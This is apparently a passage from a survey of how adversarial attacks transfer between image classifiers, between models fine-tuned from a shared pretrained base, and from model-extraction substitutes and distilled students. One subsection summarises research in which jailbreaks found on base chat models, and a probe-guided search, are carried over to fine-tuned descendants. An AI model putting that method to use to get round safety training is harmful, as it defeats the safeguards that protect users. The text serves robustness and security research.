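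Useful features are probably not the only cause of alignment. BenShmuel trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs, giving each network its own random starting weights and different batches of pictures. In one pair, the directions in which an attack would push an image were almost at right angles before training. After one training step, the average angle was below 40°, although both networks were still right only half the time. BenShmuel found that early updates to the networks' first layers point in similar directions even when the pictures differ, and suggests that the effect could appear with data that contain nothing to learn. A small angle does not guarantee that an attack will transfer, because BenShmuel counted opposite directions as aligned, and an attack that pushes the target the opposite way would not fool it. Still, the general properties of their inputs and the way they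 train can make two networks related before either has learned a predictive pattern.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, easily made adversarial examples that fool only one network, which would be hard if all adversarial examples worked by reversing features that networks share. He trained eleven ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then searched for changes to images that led one network to a chosen wrong label while the other ten, on average, still gave the right answer. Finally, he tested whether these examples transferred to newly trained ResNet-18s that had not been used in the search.

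| Attack | Success on the original network | Targeted transfer to a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Built to spare the other ten | 98.6% | 0.8% |

Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The two networks share their task, data and architecture in both rows, yet the transfer rate falls from about half to almost zero. A network therefore has many weaknesses of its own as well as shared ones, and the standard attack happens to find many that are shared. The transfer rate depends on the method that chose the inputs as well as on the pair of networks.

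Nakkiran also repeated the mislabelling experiment with his alterations. The new network got only 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 23.7% with standard alterations. His pictures were also labelled with the original network's answers, so the result is evidence against the idea that any large set of pictures labelled this way is enough to reproduce a network. Engstrom and colleagues add that the result fits the trend across their five architectures, since alterations from which a network learned nothing useful also failed to transfer. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the data alone decide which features a network learns. This leaves a weaker form of their account, in which shared fragile patterns explain much of the transfer seen with standard attacks but not every adversarial example.

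### Different training objectives

Networks can share their data and architecture and still learn from different objectives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compared four:

- Supervised learning predicts labels supplied by people.
- Contrastive learning gives two altered versions of one picture similar internal activations.
- Masked image modelling fills in hidden patches of a picture.
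- Diffusion training removes added noise.

Only the first needs labels. To turn the other networks into classifiers, the researchers trained a simple linear layer on top of each.

Li and colleagues first built training sets that contained only the robust or only the non-robust features of a supervised network. On CIFAR-10, contrastive learning reached 79% of its normal accuracy with the robust features but only 43% with the non-robust ones. The lowest figure for non-robust features among the four objectives was 31%. The non-robust features that help a supervised network are thus much less useful to networks that learn in other ways. Li and colleagues describe these features as shortcuts tied to a training objective.

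Transfer followed the same division. Adversarial examples transferred easily between three supervised networks with different architectures (a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network), but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network that both used ResNet-50. Sharing a task, pictures and an architecture was therefore not enough to produce much transfer. This narrows the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because what two networks learn in common depends on how they are trained as well as on the data.

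This does not show that the objective generally matters more than architecture. Attacks made on a ResNet transferred much less well to ViT, which is also a classifier, than to other convolutional networks. In Mamede and colleagues' more recent tests, the importance of a shared architecture depended on the attack. Attacks can also transfer between networks with different objectives. Springer and colleagues raised targeted transfer from a ResNet-50 proxy to CLIP from 0.4% to 27% by changing how the proxy was trained.

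### Predicting a single case

A transfer rate is an average over many inputs. Katzir and Elovici asked instead whether anyone could predict how one altered image would affect one target. They gave the hypothetical attacker nearly every advantage, with a proxy network that had the same architecture, training method and training images as the targets and differed only in its random starting weights.

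They first made 100 adversarial examples on the proxy from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits, then tried all 100,000 on 100 target networks. On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets and led 2% of them to the same wrong digit as the proxy. On CIFAR-10, with a larger network and 10,000 examples, the averages were 36% and 23%. Very few examples fooled every target.

An average of 36% could mean that every example fools 36 of the 100 targets, or that 36% of the examples fool all of them and the rest fool none. In the second case, an attacker who could tell the two groups apart would know every outcome in advance. The actual examples did not divide this sharply. Success depended heavily on the original picture. Among the digits, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.02 across different alterations of one image, compared with 0.18 across all examples. A transfer rate measured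 on one set of pictures may therefore not hold for another. On CIFAR-10, different alterations of one picture could also fool different sets of targets.

Katzir and Elovici then tested how much the choice of proxy matters. They trained 102 CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their starting weights, and used two as proxies and 100 as targets. Using identical attack settings, they made 10,000 matching examples on each proxy and checked whether the two members of each pair had the same outcome on each target. The outcomes agreed in 82% of cases for targeted attacks and 80% for untargeted ones, but most of this agreement came from examples that fooled none of the targets. Without them, agreement fell to 14% and 27%, respectively.

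An invented example shows how the higher percentages can mislead. If two unrelated proxies each produce examples that work 10% of the time, both will fail in 81% of cases and both will succeed in 1%, so their outcomes will agree 82% of the time by chance. Without the joint failures, they agree in only 1 of 19 cases, or about 5%. The lower percentages in the real experiment therefore shouldn't be compared with a coin toss, because leaving out joint failures removes cases of agreement. They do show that in most of the remaining cases, only one of the two proxies' matching examples worked.

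Katzir and Elovici explain this through decision boundaries, the borders between regions of inputs that get different answers. An altered image fools the target only if the alteration moves it across one of the target's boundaries. Where training images are sparse, the random starting weights largely determine where those boundaries lie. The linear student in the theory section similarly kept its starting weights in directions that its data did not cover.

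Katzir and Elovici's conclusion that predicting a single case is practically impossible without the target's weights is too strong. Their attack produces images very close to the proxy's boundary, where a small difference between two networks can change the outcome. With larger alterations, outcomes can become much more certain. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit on CIFAR-10 from 4 to 16 brightness levels, untargeted success against the four targets rose from 42–71% to 91–99%. If 99% of examples work, the average is a good guide to the next one. But on the larger photographs, the same limit gave only 44–81%, which would still be too unreliable for the attacker in Katzir and Elovici's example, who has one chance to get past an airport's face recognition system.

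Their last experiment used 100 random forests as targets. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and is not a neural network. The digit examples fooled the forests 74% of the time, compared with 8% for networks built exactly like the proxy. The forests were less closely related to the proxy but had the higher transfer rate, most likely because they are easier to fool. Across the examples, success against networks correlated only weakly with success against forests (0.24).

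### Better proxies

A proxy can also become more useful without becoming more closely linked to any target. Springer and colleagues compared ordinary ResNet-50 proxies with ones trained on attacked images, which makes a network more robust. The strength of the training attacks determined how robust each proxy became. The table gives the targeted success rates of the attack that raises the raw score, tested on the same 1,000 photographs.

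| Target | Ordinary proxy | Slightly robust proxy (strength 0.1) | More robust proxy (strength 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The slightly robust proxy did better against all ten targets compared, including these five. It shared no more data, starting weights or outputs with them than before, so a closer link to one target cannot explain the improvement. At still higher strengths, transfer to ordinary networks declined.

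Springer and colleagues think that slightly robust networks rely on features that many other networks use, while very robust networks ignore too many of the fragile ones. Some of their evidence comes from a companion study, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), in which Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon altered unrelated pictures to produce the same activations in a chosen network as a set of test pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 then classified the altered pictures correctly 58% of the time when the chosen network was another ordinary ResNet-50, 80% when it was a slightly robust one and 56% when it was much more robust. Two ordinary networks with the same architecture and training data therefore had less in common than either would be expected to have with a slightly robust network. This counts against a simple version of the shared-features account, in which any two ordinary networks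 learn much the same fragile patterns.

Zhang and colleagues instead explain the rise and fall as a trade-off between smoothness and gradient alignment. Their results also show how much a proxy's training can matter. They tried untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 4 brightness levels. Attacks made with an ordinary proxy succeeded 54% of the time, compared with only 14% for a proxy trained on pictures with patches pasted in from other pictures. Success rose to 83% with a proxy trained using two methods that make a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights and inputs. All three proxies had the same task and started from the same photographs.

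The two explanations could both be true, since a smoother network may also rely on more widely shared features. Either way, differences in proxy quality are large enough to be mistaken for the effect of a closer link.

### The limits of comparing finished networks

Many of these comparisons change several things at once. CLIP differs from a ResNet-50 classifier in design, data and objective, so the low transfer rate between them cannot be attributed to any one difference. Li and colleagues' pair of ResNet-50s is more informative because both networks use the same design and pictures. Katzir and Elovici's networks come closest to a controlled experiment because they differ only in their starting weights.

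Transfer between separately trained networks is the baseline for judging the effect of closer links, but its rate varies widely. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 0.8% for Nakkiran's specially built targeted examples to 99% for Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attacks with large alterations. With a 99% baseline, a shared base or distillation could add at most one percentage point, even if it made two networks much more alike. A comparison with a control therefore also needs a baseline low enough for an increase to show.

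## Comparisons of models made from the same pretrained base

Most developers take a general model that someone else has published and train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) rather than train a large network from scratch. Two models fine-tuned from the same base start with identical weights, unlike the separately trained networks. How similar they remain depends on how far fine-tuning moves those weights.

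### What fine-tuning leaves in place

The lightest method freezes the base and trains only a new final layer, the head, which reads the base's last activations. Let $g(x)$ be those activations and $W_k$ the head's weights for class $k$, so that the score for class $k$ is $f_k(x)=W_k\cdot g(x)$. An alteration $\delta$ can change the answer only by moving $g$. If the current answer is $y$, its lead over another class $j$ changes by

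$$(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big[g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big],$$

and the size of that change is at most $\|W_y-W_j\|$ times the distance the activations move. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, derive a guarantee from this. No alteration can change the answer if it moves the activations by less than

$$\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|}.$$

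Suppose that for one head this minimum comes from a lead of 3 and a weight difference of length 2. The activations must then move by at least 1.5 before the head can err. An alteration that moves them by 10 exceeds that threshold and probably those of many other heads on the same base, whatever their tasks. It may not make every head err, because movement at right angles to a head's weight differences does not change its prediction. An unstable base therefore makes shared failures likely but not certain.

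Other methods change the inside of the network. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds a correction that is the product of two thin matrices. In a Transformer whose layers are 768 numbers wide, a full matrix has 589,824 weights and a rank-8 correction has 12,288, or about 2% as many. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but it starts from a network that already works and often uses a modest amount of data. Like the linear student in the theory section, a fully tuned network may keep parts of the base's processing that the new task never uses.

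Full fine-tuning can remove a base's strengths as well as its weaknesses. Nern and colleagues took a base trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. With only a new head for CIFAR-10, the model classified 42.2% of attacked pictures correctly. With full fine-tuning, this fell to 3.9%, although accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 70.9% to 94.2%. The opposite happened with a robust base trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, where accuracy on attacked pictures was 15.8% with a new head and rose to 38.4% with full fine-tuning. The base's stability before tuning was a useful guide to the robustness of a model with a new head, but not to that of a fully tuned one.

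### 352 classifiers from 21 bases

Arakelyan and colleagues varied the coupling more systematically than anyone else. They started from 21 bases, which covered five architectures and nine methods of training without labels, and made classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a dataset of pet breeds and a dataset of flower types. They tuned some classifiers in full and, in others, only the one or three added layers. Each of the 352 classifiers served as a target for attacks built on other classifiers from the same base, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. For each comparison, they measured how far the transferred attack fell short of a direct attack on the target.

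The shortfall was largest when the proxy and target differed in tuning mode, with all weights tuned in one and only the added layers tuned in the other. It was second largest when they differed in dataset, and smallest when they differed in the number of added layers.

This ranking partly reflects the target's own properties. When the target's base was frozen, attacks from proxies were nearly as effective as a direct attack. Full fine-tuning of the target greatly weakened those attacks, and using a proxy that matched the target's recipe more closely hardly helped. Arakelyan and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models' predictions were on attacked images. This uncertainty depended strongly on the target's tuning mode, with an F statistic (variation between groups relative to variation within them) of 1,239, compared with 0.5 for the proxy's tuning mode.

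They then attacked the bases themselves. A base without a head makes no predictions, so this attack alters an image until the base's activations point in a very different direction. It transferred better than almost all the attacks from proxies and often approached the success of direct attacks, even on fully tuned targets.

One likely reason is that an attack on a proxy's answers exploits the peculiarities of its head. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this by putting two heads on one frozen base, one to classify pictures and one to mark out the objects in them (segmentation). An attack on the segmentation head reduced classification accuracy from 96.3% to 40.6%. An attack on the base's activations reduced it to 0.1% and harmed segmentation nearly as much as the attack on the segmentation head did.

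Arakelyan and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the whole training recipe but not the final weights. From one ResNet-50 base, they made two matching sets of classifiers that differed only in batch size, the number of images in each training step. One set supplied the targets and the other the proxies. On average, attacks on the base alone worked at least as well as attacks on the proxies. This shows that knowing the recipe added little to having the base. It doesn't show that the base matters more than the recipe, because the proxies were made from the same base. The two attacks also had different aims, and a better attack on the proxies might have benefited more from the recipe.

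The attack on the base model beat a black-box method that Arakelyan and colleagues describe as strong, but this comparison is also weaker than it sounds. They allowed the method only 10 queries per image, and they say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

Some of the high transfer rates may simply come from classifiers that had barely learned the task, since the study counts a target's ordinary mistakes as successful attacks. The five bases trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had average rates of 88–90% on CIFAR-10 and 98–99% on CIFAR-100, close to the 90% and 99% error rates of random guessing. The other bases had average rates of 48–63% on CIFAR-10 and 64–85% on CIFAR-100.

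The larger gap in the design is that every proxy shared its target's base. The study can rank the differences between such models, but without proxies from another base as a control, it cannot measure how much sharing a base increases transfer.

### Light and full fine-tuning

Two other studies compare tuning methods using attacks made on the base model. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, tuned vision Transformers for ten classification tasks. Pulfer and colleagues tuned theirs on ImageNet and tested them on ten of its easier classes. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the tuned models got wrong. The names in the first column are pretraining methods.

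| Study and base | New head only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues, DINOv2 | 99.8% | 89.6% | 7.6% |
| Pulfer and colleagues, MAE | 93.8% | 84.4% | 12.7% |
| Pulfer and colleagues, MSN | 90.1% | 86.0% | 15.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues, MAE | – | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, DINO | – | 94.3% | 88.1% |
| Zheng and colleagues, AugReg | – | 95.8% | 96.4% |

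LoRA preserved most of the base's weakness in both studies, but the results for full fine-tuning differed widely. With fully fine-tuned MAE bases, the attacks caused errors on 12.7% of pictures in one study and 94.8% in the other.

The size of the alterations probably explains part of this difference. Zheng and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10 brightness levels per pixel, while Pulfer and colleagues aimed for a typical change of about 2.5. The fine-tuning data may explain another part. ImageNet has over a million varied pictures, many more than a set such as CIFAR-10, and long and varied training should weaken a base's influence, as predicted in the theory section. The easy test classes would also have kept errors down. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know how much each contributed.

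The averages from Zheng and colleagues are also too close to 100% to show much difference between tuning methods. An older and weaker attack in the same study, which applies one fixed pattern to every picture, shows the difference better. It caused errors on 23% of pictures in models made from the DINO base by full fine-tuning, 49% after LoRA and 57% after AdaptFormer, another light method that adds small trainable modules. With a base trained to resist attacks, Zheng and colleagues' own attack succeeded almost 10 percentage points more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. Lighter tuning seems to keep more of a base's weaknesses, though the size of the effect varies widely.

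### Descendants of CLIP

Many systems built for other tasks use the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) attacked more than 20 of these systems using only public CLIP encoders. The systems labelled regions of a picture, detected objects, wrote captions or answered questions. The attack changed the picture's pixels by at most 8 brightness levels to push the encoder's activations for each patch away from their original direction.

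The next table shows results for five systems that label regions. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, and 100 is perfect. Bold marks cases where the proxy and the target used the same encoder design.

| Target and its encoder | No attack | Proxy: ViT-B | Proxy: ConvNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, ViT-B | 54.1 | **6.1** | 30.8 |
| SAN, ViT-L | 57.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| ZSSeg, ViT-B | 46.9 | **8.3** | 6.3 |
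| FC-CLIP, ResNet-50 | 51.8 | 8.8 | 6.0 |
| FC-CLIP, ConvNeXt-L | 57.0 | 24.8 | **0.9** |

Attacks usually did more damage when the proxy's encoder matched the target's, but attacks from a different encoder also did severe damage, and slightly more in the case of ZSSeg. The differing encoders could not have had the same weights, because their designs differ. Hu and colleagues attribute the transfer between them to their similar pretraining. To support this, they kept the proxy's architecture the same and changed its pretraining. Attacks transferred much less from encoders trained to classify pictures than from those trained to match pictures with text.

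Object detectors built on CLIP allow a comparison within a single model, because they rely most heavily on what CLIP learned when they detect classes of object absent from their detection training. Under the most effective attack, the detectors kept 29% of their normal score on familiar classes but only 14% on new ones.

The attacks did less damage when language mattered more. LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts pictures, scored 54.1% on questions about unaltered pictures. Its score fell to 37.6% after an attack made with the ViT-B encoder and to 50.2% after one made with ConvNeXt-L. LLaVA uses neither encoder. Hu and colleagues suggest that such models can often guess an answer from the wording of the question.

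### Fine-tuned language models

Tan, Wen and colleagues ran a similar test with jailbreaks in *One Leak Away* (2025). They fine-tuned each of eight published chat models for five purposes, including general instructions, programming and school mathematics. They then searched for jailbreaks on the original models with a standard automated method and tried them on the tuned versions. Jailbreaks found on a tuned model's own base consistently worked better on it than those found on unrelated bases.

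Even so, many of the prompts stopped working after fine-tuning. For descendants of Llama 2 7B, 24.4% of the prompts worked on both the base and the tuned model, while the same search run directly on the tuned models succeeded 47.4% of the time. Across the eight bases, transferred attacks worked between a third and just over half as often as direct ones. Llama 2 7B was also an exception to the advantage of using the true base. A method that did not use the base succeeded in 40.2% of attempts against its descendants, but in only 0.6–21.8% against the other seven families.

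Tan's team also tested whether they could predict from the base's activations which jailbreaks would transfer. They trained a linear classifier (a probe) on some of the tuned models and tested it on one they had held back. In the deeper layers of Llama 2 7B, it was right about 75% of the time or more, even when the held-back model was the only one tuned for mathematics. This accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the prompts transferred. If only 24.4% did, as in the main test, a rule that always predicted no transfer would be right 75.6% of the time.

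Better evidence comes from an attack that uses the probes to guide its search. Its success rate was 63–89% on descendants not used in the search, higher than the standard method achieved with direct access to them. The attack also differs from the standard method in how it searches, so the probes may not account for all of the improvement. Tan and colleagues also started from chat models with safety training, so the tuned versions may have inherited gaps in that training as well as weaknesses from pretraining.

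By contrast, *Snare* (2026), a paper on defending language models, reports that jailbreaks found on base models never worked on LoRA versions of the same models. Those versions were trained to defeat automated searches for jailbreaks, whereas Tan's models were trained on ordinary tasks. Evidently, a small change to the weights can remove a weakness if the training targets it, so the amount of fine-tuning alone does not determine what a model inherits.

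### Identifying the base from a model's answers

An outsider can sometimes work out which pretrained base a model was built on. In *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021) paired ordinary photographs with pictures computed to produce nearly the same activations in a candidate base, though the computed pictures often looked like noise to a person. A classifier built on that base should usually give both pictures in a pair the same label. The researchers made pairs for each candidate, sent them to the unknown classifier, and chose the candidate with the most matching labels, or none if there were too few matches.

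Researchers tested 126 classifiers built on seven frozen bases, using 100 pairs per candidate and seeing only each classifier's top answer. They identified the base correctly every time, and 50 pairs would have been enough. The method was less reliable when no candidate was right. It wrongly named a base for 5 of 18 classifiers built on a network outside the list and 5 of 36 trained from scratch.

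Classifiers with few possible answers are harder to identify because their answers match more often by chance. Pairs made for VGG19 matched 66–86% of the time on cat-or-dog classifiers built on a related network, VGG16, but only 4–13% of the time on classifiers with 100 classes.

Fine-tuning weakens the fingerprint, much as it weakens transferred attacks. Identification generally became less accurate as fine-tuning changed more of the base's layers. The signal fell most clearly in three networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using running averages that shift during fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues could still identify all 126 classifiers without the last block of layers, but only 83 without the last two blocks.

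### Weights, architecture or pretraining data

Models with a common base usually share its architecture, pretraining data and training objective as well as its weights, and any of these could give them the same weaknesses. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better to a model from its own base than from an unrelated base, but the inherited weights are only one possible reason.

Some evidence does suggest that shared weights matter. Pulfer and colleagues also tested whether attacks transferred between 18 vision bases, many of which had similar Transformer designs and ImageNet pretraining but different objectives. Transfer was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was more likely between different sizes of one model family, though still inconsistent. In the DINOv2 family, the smaller models were also distilled from the largest. Sharing an architecture and pretraining images was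 therefore not enough to make transfer reliable.

Full fine-tuning provides a second clue, because it changes a model's weights but not its architecture or pretraining history. In the DINOv2 case, it cut the errors from 99.8% to 7.6%. If the architecture or pretraining data alone had caused the weakness, it should have remained. Another possible explanation is that full fine-tuning made the network harder to fool with any attack. That seems unlikely to account for so large a drop, since ordinary training seldom produces robust networks, but only a direct attack on the tuned model could rule it out.

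Chen and colleagues fingerprinted models descended from seven pretrained bases. Two of the bases were AlexNets with the same architecture, trained by different organisations. The method told the descendants of these two apart without a mistake, so the inherited weights left a trace that the architecture alone could not explain. But that trace is a pattern of activations and need not be a weakness.

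The CLIP results show that failures can transfer between models that don't share weights. Transfer between encoders of different designs must come from something else, such as the training objective or the data. More than one kind of link also affected transfer among Mamede and colleagues' deepfake detectors.

A cleaner experiment would pretrain two bases with the same architecture, data and objective but different random starting weights, then fine-tune both in the same way. Let $T_{\text{same}}$ be the transfer rate between two models from one base, $T_{\text{twin}}$ the rate between models from the two twin bases, and $T_{\text{other}}$ the rate between models from unrelated bases. Then

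$$T_{\text{same}}-T_{\text{other}}=\underbrace{(T_{\text{same}}-T_{\text{twin}})}_{\text{inherited weights}}+\underbrace{(T_{\text{twin}}-T_{\text{other}})}_{\text{architecture, data and objective}}.$$

A comparison with unrelated bases gives only the total on the left. Developers rarely publish two bases pretrained the same way, because pretraining a large model twice is expensive. Some suitable language models exist, including some that Tang and colleagues used to study how preferences are passed on.

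## Experiments that train one classifier on another's outputs

Researchers can use distillation to link two networks and compare them with a control that lacks the link, without pretraining any base model twice. Such experiments have tested whether failures transfer from student to teacher and from teacher to student.

### Substitutes trained by querying

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used it to find adversarial examples for a target whose weights they did not have. Attackers could already train a proxy on their own labelled data, but labelling a large dataset is expensive, so Papernot's team trained a substitute on synthetic inputs labelled by the target. They used the substitute's derivatives to choose further inputs that would show where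 the target's answers change. They then attacked the substitute and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the target.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method beyond neural networks. Neural networks and logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, could each serve as substitutes for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees. According to *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), attacks using such substitutes also fooled commercial classifiers from Google, Amazon and MetaMind.

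Attacks can transfer to a commercial service without using its answers, so a successful attack does not show how much those answers contributed. The 2018 paper also describes researchers who attacked Clarifai, another commercial classifier, without sending it any queries while building the attack. They used a group of ImageNet networks as the proxy, and 18% of their targeted examples worked.

### Exact copies and trained copies

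Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, tested the closest link that queries can create. They call a copy functionally equivalent if it gives the same output as the target on every input. Such a copy can have different weights. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it does not change the network's output.

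Their method, which works on networks with one hidden layer, calculates the weights and uses only a little training at the end to repair numerical errors. As the input moves along a line, the network's scores change linearly between kinks, which occur wherever a hidden unit switches on or off. The change of slope at a kink reveals that unit's weights up to scale, and algebra then gives the final layer. For networks with up to 400,000 weights, the copies agreed with their targets on at least 99.3% of test pictures of handwritten digits. Every adversarial example that fooled a copy also fooled its target.

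This 100% transfer rate is expected of two models that compute almost the same function. The comparison has no control, such as an independently trained network of the same size, so the excess transfer is unknown. The method also needs the target's raw scores to 64-bit precision, and it does not extend to deeper networks, where kinks from many layers are mixed together.

Students that learn from a target's answers are much less exact copies. Jagielski and colleagues trained students on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, and varied what the students shared with the target. The table gives the students' fidelity to the target.

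| Shared with the target | Ordinary test pictures | Adversarial pictures | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither starting weights nor order of training pictures | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Order of pictures only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Both | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

The students' fidelity fell by 20 to 28 points when the test pictures were adversarial examples made on the target. Sharing only the starting weights did not help. This does not contradict the shared-start theorem, which covers only the first training step and not the weaknesses of the finished models. Even students with the same starting weights and the same order of pictures fell well short of a perfect match, because small variations in GPU arithmetic made the networks diverge.

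### Agreement on ordinary inputs

In *Army of Thieves*, Jindal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) give a clearer example of how fidelity can reveal little about transfer. Their target was a ResNet-34 trained to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained students of five designs on the target's top answer for each of about 30,000 ImageNet photographs. They then altered pictures by up to 8 brightness levels per pixel to fool each student, and tested those pictures on the target.

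| Student's design | Best agreement with the target | Transfer to the target |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B2 | 87.1% | 54.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.3% | 71.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 75.3% | 97.6% |
| AlexNet | 64.3% | 59.7% |

The EfficientNet agreed with the target most often but was the second-worst proxy. The student with the target's own design was by far the best proxy, although it agreed with the target on only three out of four pictures. Jindal and colleagues conclude that students of other designs learned to give the right answers but drew the boundaries between classes in different places.

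A shared design does not explain the whole 97.6%. With ActiveThief, an earlier extraction method, a student with the target's design reached almost the same agreement, 75.7%, but only 57.4% of its adversarial examples transferred. Jindal and colleagues took the 57.4% figure from another paper, so the two tests may differ. We also can't tell how much the target's answers added, because there was no independently trained ResNet-34 for comparison. The transfer rate from such a network could be high, since about half of the standard targeted attacks on Nakkiran's ResNet-18 transferred to an unlinked one under the same limit on pixel changes.

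Agreement is a poor guide partly because any two accurate models agree often. The target was right on 92.2% of the test pictures and the EfficientNet on up to 87.6%, so most of their 87.1% agreement came from pictures that both got right.

Perfect agreement would not be enough either, as the linear students in the theory section showed. The same holds for deep networks. Let $m_T(x)$ be the lead of the right class over its nearest rival in the teacher's scores, and $m_S(x)$ the same lead in the student's. If the two leads are equal at $x$, then after a small step $\delta$ they differ by about

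$$m_S(x+\delta)-m_T(x+\delta)\approx \delta\cdot\big[\nabla m_S(x)-\nabla m_T(x)\big].$$

Training the student to match the teacher at $x$ does not control the right-hand side, unless other training inputs happen to lie in the direction of the step. Suppose both leads are 2 at $x$, and in one direction the student's lead falls by 30 per unit of distance while the teacher's falls by 1. A step of 0.1 in that direction lowers the student's lead to −1 and the teacher's to 1.9, so the student makes an error and the teacher does not.

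### Copies of BERT classifiers

Experiments on text gave similar results. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a public pretrained language model, into targets that classified the sentiment of reviews or the topic of news articles and blog posts. Starting from public BERT models, they then fine-tuned students on the targets' probabilities for other texts, and attacked the students by putting typing errors into the most influential words.

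He and colleagues compared their attack, which uses the student's gradients, with three attacks that do not. They report that theirs was more than twice as effective in the best case. On one set of reviews, for example, 48.6% of their examples transferred, against 18–28% for the other attacks. They did not compare linked models with unlinked ones, so how much extraction increased transfer remains unknown, particularly because the students and targets were already related through BERT.

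Their other experiments are more useful for studying coupling. In one, they kept the target and the queries the same but gave the student only the target's top answer instead of its probabilities. Transfer fell by 8 to 15 percentage points across the four tasks, while the student's accuracy fell by less than 3. This suggests that probabilities carry information about a target's weaknesses that the top answer alone leaves out. But the difference could also arise because training on probabilities makes students smoother, and He and colleagues did not try the attacks on an unrelated target.

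Another experiment varied the sizes of the models. When the target was made from the smaller version of BERT, 47.5% of attacks transferred from a student of the same size and 37.2% from a larger one. When the target was made from the larger version, 59.3% transferred from a student of the same size and 42.7% from a smaller one. The students' accuracies differed by only about one point, so accuracy could not have predicted these differences. But the two versions of BERT were pretrained separately, so a student of the same size shared the target's pretrained weights as well as its architecture.

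Sending five times as many queries raised transfer by 6 to 12 points on three of the four tasks and slightly lowered it on the fourth. The theory for linear models suggests the variety of the queries should matter more than their number. These results do not test that prediction well, because a larger sample of reviews or news is usually more varied too.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

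A student can have low fidelity even when it has the capacity to copy its teacher exactly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled one ResNet-56 into another on CIFAR-100, and the student's predictions could still be very different from the teacher's. Adding artificial pictures to the distillation data raised fidelity but lowered accuracy on the test pictures. Closer imitation is not always an advantage, since a perfect copy would repeat all of its teacher's mistakes.

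More recent studies also find a gap between students and teachers, but their results differ on how much it matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), fidelity never reached 100%, whatever the size of the dataset. Compared with training a student on labels, distillation improved accuracy most where it also raised fidelity most. By contrast, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distilled language models resembled their teachers more than ordinarily fine-tuned ones, but that this resemblance was only weakly related to their performance. The way resemblance is measured may explain part of this disagreement. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) notes that earlier work on language models mostly compared next-token predictions, and it compares complete responses instead.

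### Images that fool the teacher

The best evidence on whether a student inherits its teacher's adversarial weaknesses comes from Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*. They attacked a teacher with 5,000 altered ImageNet photographs, kept the roughly 85% that fooled it, and showed those to two kinds of student. The control students had trained only on the correct labels. The distilled students had trained on the same labels and had also imitated the teacher in one of three ways:

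- matching its probabilities for every class
- matching its activations at a middle layer
- contrastive distillation, which makes the student's late activations resemble the teacher's for the same picture and differ from the teacher's for pictures of other classes

The next table gives the control's transfer rate and the excess over it, in percentage points, for each type of distillation. The excess is calculated from the published rates. The first four rows are from ImageNet and the last three are from CIFAR-100.

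| Teacher and student | Control student | Probabilities | Middle layer | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 44.2% | +7.8 | +4.2 | +6.3 |
| VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3% | +7.5 | +17.5 | +8.2 |
| VGG19 to ResNet18 | 36.2% | +6.8 | +11.5 | +12.8 |
| ViT to ResNet18 | 21.9% | −0.4 | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| WideResNet to ShuffleNet | 31.2% | +17.4 | +31.4 | +18.2 |
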